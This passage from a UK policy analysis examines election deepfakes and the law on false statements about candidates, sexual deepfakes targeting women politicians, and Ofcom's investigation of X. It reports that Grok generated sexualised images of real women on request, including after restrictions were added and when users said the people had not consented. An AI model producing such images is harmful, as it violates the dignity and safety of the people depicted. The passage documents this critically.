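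The same submission contains evidence that should have tempered the concern. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, looked for AI-made disinformation during the 2024 general election. They confirmed only 16 viral cases and found no evidence that the disinformation had meaningfully affected the result. However, they were worried about realistic parody that some voters took as fact, and about pornographic deepfakes.

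The finding is reassuring about the national result in 2024 but less so about a single seat. Woolas won by 103 votes, and a fake could change a result that close without showing up in a national study. The tools have improved a great deal since then. People have used Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's xAI, to make fake videos of British politicians, Mortimer reports, and deepfakes have targeted the former prime minister Keir Starmer and the London mayor Sadiq Khan.

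Fakes can also do serious harm without changing any votes. Penketh describes a teacher who had volunteered as a canvasser for Labour and went into hiding after false claims that she was racist. Section 106 covers only candidates, so it would not have protected her even during an election.

### The recommendations and the government's reply

The Conference dealt with section 106 in both reports. In paragraph 57(g) of the first, it asked the government to review how to make the intention behind the section "enforceable and able to keep pace with technological developments in AI and deepfakes". It asked that the review consider the difficulty of disproving the defence of belief and whether to widen the offence beyond personal character and conduct, but it did not recommend widening it.

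In paragraph 213 of its second report, the Conference asked how any updated law could work against disinformation online. It also wanted a review of the false communications offence, so that a new law on election statements would not repeat that offence's problems. It asked the government to ensure that the law on false statements about candidates explicitly covered creating deepfakes, partly because of sexual deepfakes of women.

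| What the Conference asked for | What the government replied |
|---|---|
| Make section 106 enforceable and keep it up to date with AI (57(g)) | It is reviewing the section and will clarify it "where necessary" |
| Consider extending it beyond personal character and conduct (57(g)) | No, because courts would have to act as fact checkers |
| Consider the difficulty of disproving the belief defence (57(g)) | No answer |
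| Consider how to enforce any new law against online disinformation (213) | Platforms already have duties to deal with illegal content |
| Review the false communications offence (213) | It will monitor the offence |
| Cover the creation of deepfakes explicitly (213) | It is "carefully considering" whether the law needs this |

The government's answer on online enforcement is circular. The Conference asked about the law because so many false videos are lawful, and the enforcement duties the government cited do not cover lawful videos. The government also promised to monitor the false communications offence, which is weaker than the review the Conference requested, and ministers set no date for finishing the review of section 106.

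The silence on the belief defence matters because the defence affects the people police can most easily find. The maker of a fake may be anonymous or abroad, but a local activist who shares it usually has a name and an address. If the activist says the video looked real, prosecutors will struggle to show otherwise, especially if the fake is convincing. Abolishing the defence would be harsh, since it would criminalise voters who had been fooled. A narrower change might remove it only for people who keep publishing a video after learning that it is false. The government did not discuss either option.

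### Whether courts would become fact checkers

Ministers refused to extend section 106 to political statements. They argued that robust debate and free expression are fundamental to democracy, and that an extension would make courts "de facto fact checkers during elections" and politicise the judges.

The case against prosecuting candidates for false statements is convincing for most political claims. Candidates often accuse each other of planning to raise taxes or close hospitals, and many of these claims are partly true or depend on which figures one uses. If they could all lead to prosecution, candidates would report each other to the police throughout the campaign, and judges would have to rule on party policy days before a vote. Some candidates would avoid accurate criticism for fear of a court case.

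The objection that courts should not judge political claims is much less convincing for fabricated recordings. To decide whether the video of Freeman was false, a court would need to establish only whether he had said the words, which is an ordinary question of evidence. It would not need a view on Reform UK or on whether he ought to join it. Courts already decide harder questions under existing law. In the Woolas case, judges had to decide whether a candidate had sought the support of people who advocated violence. Parliament has also made it a crime to lie about a candidate's withdrawal, so it has accepted that courts can judge at least one false claim about politics.

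Parliament could therefore go further than the current law without adopting the broad extension that ministers rejected. It could make it an offence to publish a realistic fake recording of a candidate, whatever its subject, in order to deceive voters. Some MPs had a similar idea, and PoliticsHome reported that their amendments to the government's electoral reform bill were likely to focus narrowly on the impersonation of candidates.

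A narrow offence would still have problems. Satirists use realistic imitations, and the Turing researchers found that some voters take them literally, so the offence would have to depend on the maker's intent, not on whether anyone was fooled. It would also miss genuine footage edited to change its meaning, which can be just as misleading. Criminal law is hard to enforce against people abroad, and Full Fact told PoliticsHome that political misinformation increasingly comes from international sources. Even so, the offence would give British police a reason to investigate a video like Freeman's and platforms a legal duty to remove it, neither of which they have at present.

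### Deepfakes and the Representation of the People Bill

The Representation of the People Bill gave ministers a chance to amend section 106, but the version that MPs first debated did not deal with deepfakes. Full Fact wanted the government to issue formal guidance on whether the main election offences cover AI-generated material, and to amend the offences if they do not. It also proposed requiring campaigners to label material in which they have altered a political figure's voice or image, with civil penalties for failing to do so. Both proposals would protect satire better than a ban, but people trying to deceive voters are unlikely to label their work.

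The bill strengthens the Electoral Commission's enforcement powers and extends the rules on digital imprints, which are notices identifying who is behind online campaign material. But Chris Morris, chief executive of the charity Full Fact, told MPs that the bill "falls significantly short of its original aims" (Full Fact, 2026). In later evidence, the charity said that important amendments on online safety and media literacy had failed because they were outside the bill's scope.

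The Commons considered further amendments to the Representation of the People Bill on 2 September 2026 (Hansard, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026). The bill then went to the Lords, where nearly fifty peers spoke in a debate of more than five hours on 14 September (Harrison, *The Representation of the People Bill reaches the Lords*, 2026).

When peers returned to the bill on 30 November, several called for a ban on AI-generated fake video and audio of politicians and candidates. Baroness Hazarika, a Labour peer, cited the Freeman and Connolly videos. Mortimer reported that the government rejected a ban, arguing that there is no "reliable" way to tell what is real online.

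This objection differs from the one about fact checkers, and it applies to some kinds of ban more than others. If platforms had to find and block every political deepfake automatically, they would miss some and remove genuine videos by mistake. During an election that could be as damaging as the fakes, because a politician caught on camera could call the recording a deepfake and hope that the software would block it. But a criminal court deals with one video at a time and can hear from the person in it, examine the original file and find out where they were that day. Prosecutors would sometimes fail to prove that a recording was fake, just as they sometimes fail to prove other crimes. Courts should acquit in those cases, but the difficulty of proof does not justify having no offence.

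James Davenport, a professor of information technology who contributed to the British Computer Society's evidence, thought that watermarking everything made with AI was "probably impractical" and impossible to enforce. He preferred watermarking guaranteed originals, so that a candidate or broadcaster could prove that a recording was genuine. Journalists and voters would then have marked originals to check against, although a missing watermark would not prove that a video was fake.

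The Electoral Commission planned a pilot for the May 2026 elections to detect fakes and issue alerts within three hours. Speed matters because, as Full Fact points out, corrections to a fake released in the last days of a campaign may not reach the people who saw it. But an alert does not take the video down, and a mistaken alert would put an official body's authority behind a false claim about a candidate. The less reliable the detection software is, the more the Commission would need people to check its results, which would take up some of the three hours.

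Although the government rejected a ban, it could still amend section 106 to state that a deepfake can be a false statement, a smaller change that it told the Conference it was considering. This would settle the doubt that Full Fact raised and help a candidate shown confessing to a crime in a fake video. It would not help with a fake video of a defection, because the statement would still have to be about personal character or conduct.

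The bill remains before the Lords. UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* lists the amendments for its committee stage. Any peer can take part in that stage, and peers can propose changes again at the later report stage. If the Lords added an offence covering deepfakes, the Commons would have to agree before it became law.

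## Sexually explicit deepfakes of women candidates

A sexual deepfake can harm a candidate even when nobody believes it is real. According to Professional Security, the Conference expressed concern in its second report about "deepfake pornography targeting female MPs and candidates". In paragraph 213, the Conference described the spread of these images as "terrible" but gave no figures. The British evidence shows that the abuse happens but not how many candidates it affects.

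### Known cases

Two days before the 2024 general election, Amoakuh (2024) reported in *More than 30 female UK politicians targeted by deepfake porn campaign* that Channel 4 had found 400 digitally altered pictures of more than 30 high-profile politicians on a single website devoted to degrading women. The investigation is good evidence that prominent women were targets, but "digitally altered" can mean ordinary photo editing as well as AI. A count from one website also cannot show what share of women candidates are affected.

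Penny Mordaunt, a former Conservative cabinet minister, told BBC Newsnight that someone had put her face onto explicit videos while she was an MP. *We must fight the deepfake future* (Huxford, 2025) names Priti Patel and Angela Rayner among the other targets.

In April 2022, a fake pornographic video of Cara Hunter, a candidate in Northern Ireland, spread across the region on WhatsApp three weeks before the election. Hunter said the woman in it looked exactly like her, according to The Decoder's *Deepfake porn targets politician showing how AI can be weaponized*. She won her seat by 14 votes, so even a small effect on voters could have made her lose.

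The United States has a better estimate of how common the problem is, from a study that found nearly one in six women in Congress had been victims (The Star, *‘Form of violence’: Deepfake porn is being used to target women politicians*, 2025). The share may differ for British candidates, most of whom are far less famous. But fame is now a weaker guide to who is at risk, because some tools need only one clear photograph, and most candidates put one on their leaflets.

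Almudena Lara, who leads Ofcom's work on women and girls, told the Speaker's Conference that generative AI was making intimate image abuse more widespread. She did not give a figure for politicians.

### Ofcom's research with women MPs

In July 2025 Ofcom published *Experiences of online hate and abuse among women in politics*, a study of 23 women who were serving or former MPs. According to DIGIT, it used a survey and individual interviews, seven of them in depth. Every participant described online abuse as relentless, and routine work such as a media appearance often set it off.

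The women told Ofcom that the abuse was often misogynistic and regularly included threats of rape and death. Some came from anonymous accounts and some from people who said they were constituents. The women thought it was getting worse and that blocking or muting people did too little to protect them. The abuse affected how they did their jobs and what they felt able to say online. Some of the women said it had contributed to their decision, or that of someone they knew, to withdraw from political life.

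Zöe Franklin, a Liberal Democrat member of the Conference, told Ofcom's witnesses that women were censoring themselves while platforms failed to deal with the abuse. Lara agreed that the situation was "obviously unsustainable".

Ofcom's research partly fills a gap in the Conference's survey, which left out people who had quit Parliament. But a sample of 23 women cannot show how common an experience is, and the research covered online abuse in general, not deepfakes specifically. All the participants had won a seat at some point. Many believed that abuse deters other women from entering politics, which is plausible, but to test this Ofcom would need to interview women who decided not to stand.

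### Whether a law on false statements fits

In paragraph 213, the Conference proposed making the law on false statements about candidates explicitly cover the creation of deepfakes. The Electoral Commission has also called for section 106 to cover digitally manipulated statements, according to Full Fact.

This would suit a case like Hunter's, because a realistic video amounts to a false claim about the candidate's personal conduct. The pictures Channel 4 found are harder to bring under section 106. Visitors to a website of altered images of politicians probably know that the women never posed for them, so the pictures may humiliate the women without amounting to false statements. Writing "fake" across every image would strengthen the maker's defence but do little to help the woman.

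Section 106 also does not cover a man who makes an image for his own sexual gratification, because he is not trying to affect an election. Adding the word "deepfake" to the section would not change this.

Clare McGlynn, a law professor who has long studied image-based abuse, objects to the word "fake" because it implies a sharp divide between real and false images. Her objection suggests that sexual images are better judged by whether the woman consented.

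The Conference's approach has one practical advantage, which is that a candidate can seek an injunction under section 106 but not under the criminal offences for intimate images. That is a good reason to clarify how section 106 applies to convincing fakes, but doing so would leave out much of the abuse that prompted the recommendation.

### The offences the government relied on

In its reply to the Speaker's Conference, the government pointed to the general law on intimate images, which protects candidates in the same way as anyone else. The offences below apply in England and Wales, so a candidate in Scotland or Northern Ireland has to rely on separate laws.

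| What the person does | Law | What prosecutors must prove | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares an intimate deepfake | Section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, added by the Online Safety Act | They shared it intentionally, without the victim's consent or a reasonable belief in it | 31 January 2024 |
| Threatens to share one | Section 66B | They intended the victim, or someone who knows her, to fear that they would do it, or were reckless about causing that fear | 31 January 2024 |
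| Creates one | Section 66E of the 2003 Act, added by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | They intentionally created an image that appears to show an adult in an intimate state, without consent or a reasonable belief in it | 6 February 2026 |
| Asks someone to create one | Section 66F of the 2003 Act, added by the 2025 Act | They intentionally made the request, without the victim's consent or a reasonable belief in it | 6 February 2026 |
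| Supplies a tool for making them | New offence announced by the government | In the government's outline, that a company supplied a tool designed to create intimate images without consent | No date given when the government announced it in December 2025 |

These offences avoid most of the problems with section 106. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone was deceived or that the defendant cared about an election. The law also protects a woman before she becomes a candidate and after she loses. To convict someone of sharing an image, prosecutors do not have to prove a motive, although the maximum sentence is higher if the person wanted to cause distress or obtain sexual gratification. Threatening to share an image can be a crime even if the image does not exist.

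The offence of requesting an image applies wherever the person receiving the request is based, as ministers explained when they introduced it (Parallel Parliament's *Independent Pornography Review* (2025)). Someone in Leeds who pays a stranger abroad for a deepfake of her local candidate commits an offence, even if British police can never arrest the stranger.

The main limit is the definition of an intimate image, which covers nudity, underwear and sexual acts but may not cover a fake picture of a candidate in a bikini. Police also have to identify whoever made or shared the image, which is as difficult as it is with a false political video.

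### Grok and the delayed offence

The ban on creating sexual deepfakes took almost two years to arrive. The previous government had planned one but dropped it when the 2024 election was called, according to Ezaydi's *More than 30 female MPs have been targeted by deepfakes*. Labour then put an offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025. Ministers had still not brought the offence into force by the end of the year, when people on X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs.

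AI Forensics, a research group, examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. It found that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women, Computer Weekly reported. The study does not show how many of the images were illegal or whether any depicted politicians.

Sharing an intimate deepfake was already a crime, so the police had some power to act. But when someone asks Grok for such an image in a public reply, Grok's account posts the result, and it is arguable whether the person who asked has "shared" it. The new offence of requesting an image would resolve that doubt, but only for requests made after it came into force.

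Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer who had campaigned for the creation offence, accused the government of delay. On 12 January 2026 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, promised MPs in her statement *Tackling non-consensual sexual deepfakes on social media* that she would bring the offence into force that week. She also promised to make it a priority offence, which the Online Safety Act requires platforms to try to prevent. The creation offence took effect on 6 February. In the meantime, MPs examining intimate image abuse exchanged letters with ministers, including one about the start date, as UK Parliament's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2024) records.

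The scandal therefore seems to have sped up the introduction of an offence that Parliament had already approved. It also widened the argument beyond Grok. Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, told Kendall that many other generative AI platforms were helping people to do this (Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026)). In the Lords two days later, a peer complained that the government had been promising AI legislation since the start of the Parliament and had left damaging uncertainty about the rules (Parallel Parliament).

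### The ban on "nudification" tools

Nudification tools use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. In December 2025 the government told the Conference that it intended to make supplying them a crime, and Kendall said in January that the ban would go into the Crime and Policing Bill.

Targeting suppliers makes sense because one company can serve thousands of users, and police cannot investigate all of them. But the government described an offence for tools "designed to create" intimate images without consent. An app advertised as a way to undress women would clearly qualify, but Grok is a general chatbot, so its owner could argue that it was not designed for this purpose. A ban limited to dedicated apps would therefore not cover the product that caused the scandal. Since a much broader ban could cover ordinary image editors whose makers had taken sensible precautions,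 the offence would probably need to consider what safeguards a company had built in.

### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom opened an investigation into X on the day of Kendall's statement. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it asked whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal content and protected its users, including children. The investigation covers X as a social network, not everything people can make with Grok elsewhere.

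X restricted Grok's image editing in mid-January. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when asked, including when users said that the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom ran its own tests in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled (Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*). This was better than relying on X's account of its safeguards, because Ofcom could see what an ordinary user would see.

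On 14 October 2026 Ofcom said it was ready to decide whether X had broken the law. It had found that some users could still see pornography without verifying their age, but X had since changed its systems. Ofcom therefore narrowed the case to illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints, the parts most relevant to a candidate.

Before fining or otherwise penalising X, Ofcom would have to issue a provisional decision that the company had failed in its duties and give X a chance to respond. The case was still open after the October update, and Ofcom had made no finding for or against X on the Grok images.

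### Removing an image before polling day

The 2024 general election campaign lasted about six weeks, but Ofcom took nine months to move the X case from opening to the decision stage. A prosecution would usually also be too slow, even if prosecutors asked for the case to move faster.

A candidate's best option is usually to report the image to the platform, which must remove it quickly once it knows the image is illegal. In February 2026 ministers proposed a 48-hour limit for removing intimate images. That would be a real improvement for a candidate targeted early in the campaign, but it would help less if the image appeared the day before the vote.

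Platforms can also look for images before anyone reports them. One method, hash matching, compares each upload with digital fingerprints of images already identified as illegal. It is good at stopping copies but cannot recognise a new deepfake. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

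A website devoted to this abuse may ignore a request to remove a picture. Ofcom can ask a court to block such a site, but even a temporary order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one, Ofcom's head of online safety told a Lords committee in a letter, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026). He suggested that reasonable suspicion of a breach should be enough in urgent cases, and that orders should extend to copies of a blocked site without another hearing.

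Griffiths accepted that going through the courts would still be slow, so he raised the idea of giving Ofcom itself a new power to order a company to act during an investigation, with safeguards against misuse. This could help against a site like the one Channel 4 found. It would help a candidate in Hunter's position much less, because WhatsApp cannot read the encrypted messages people use to share a video.
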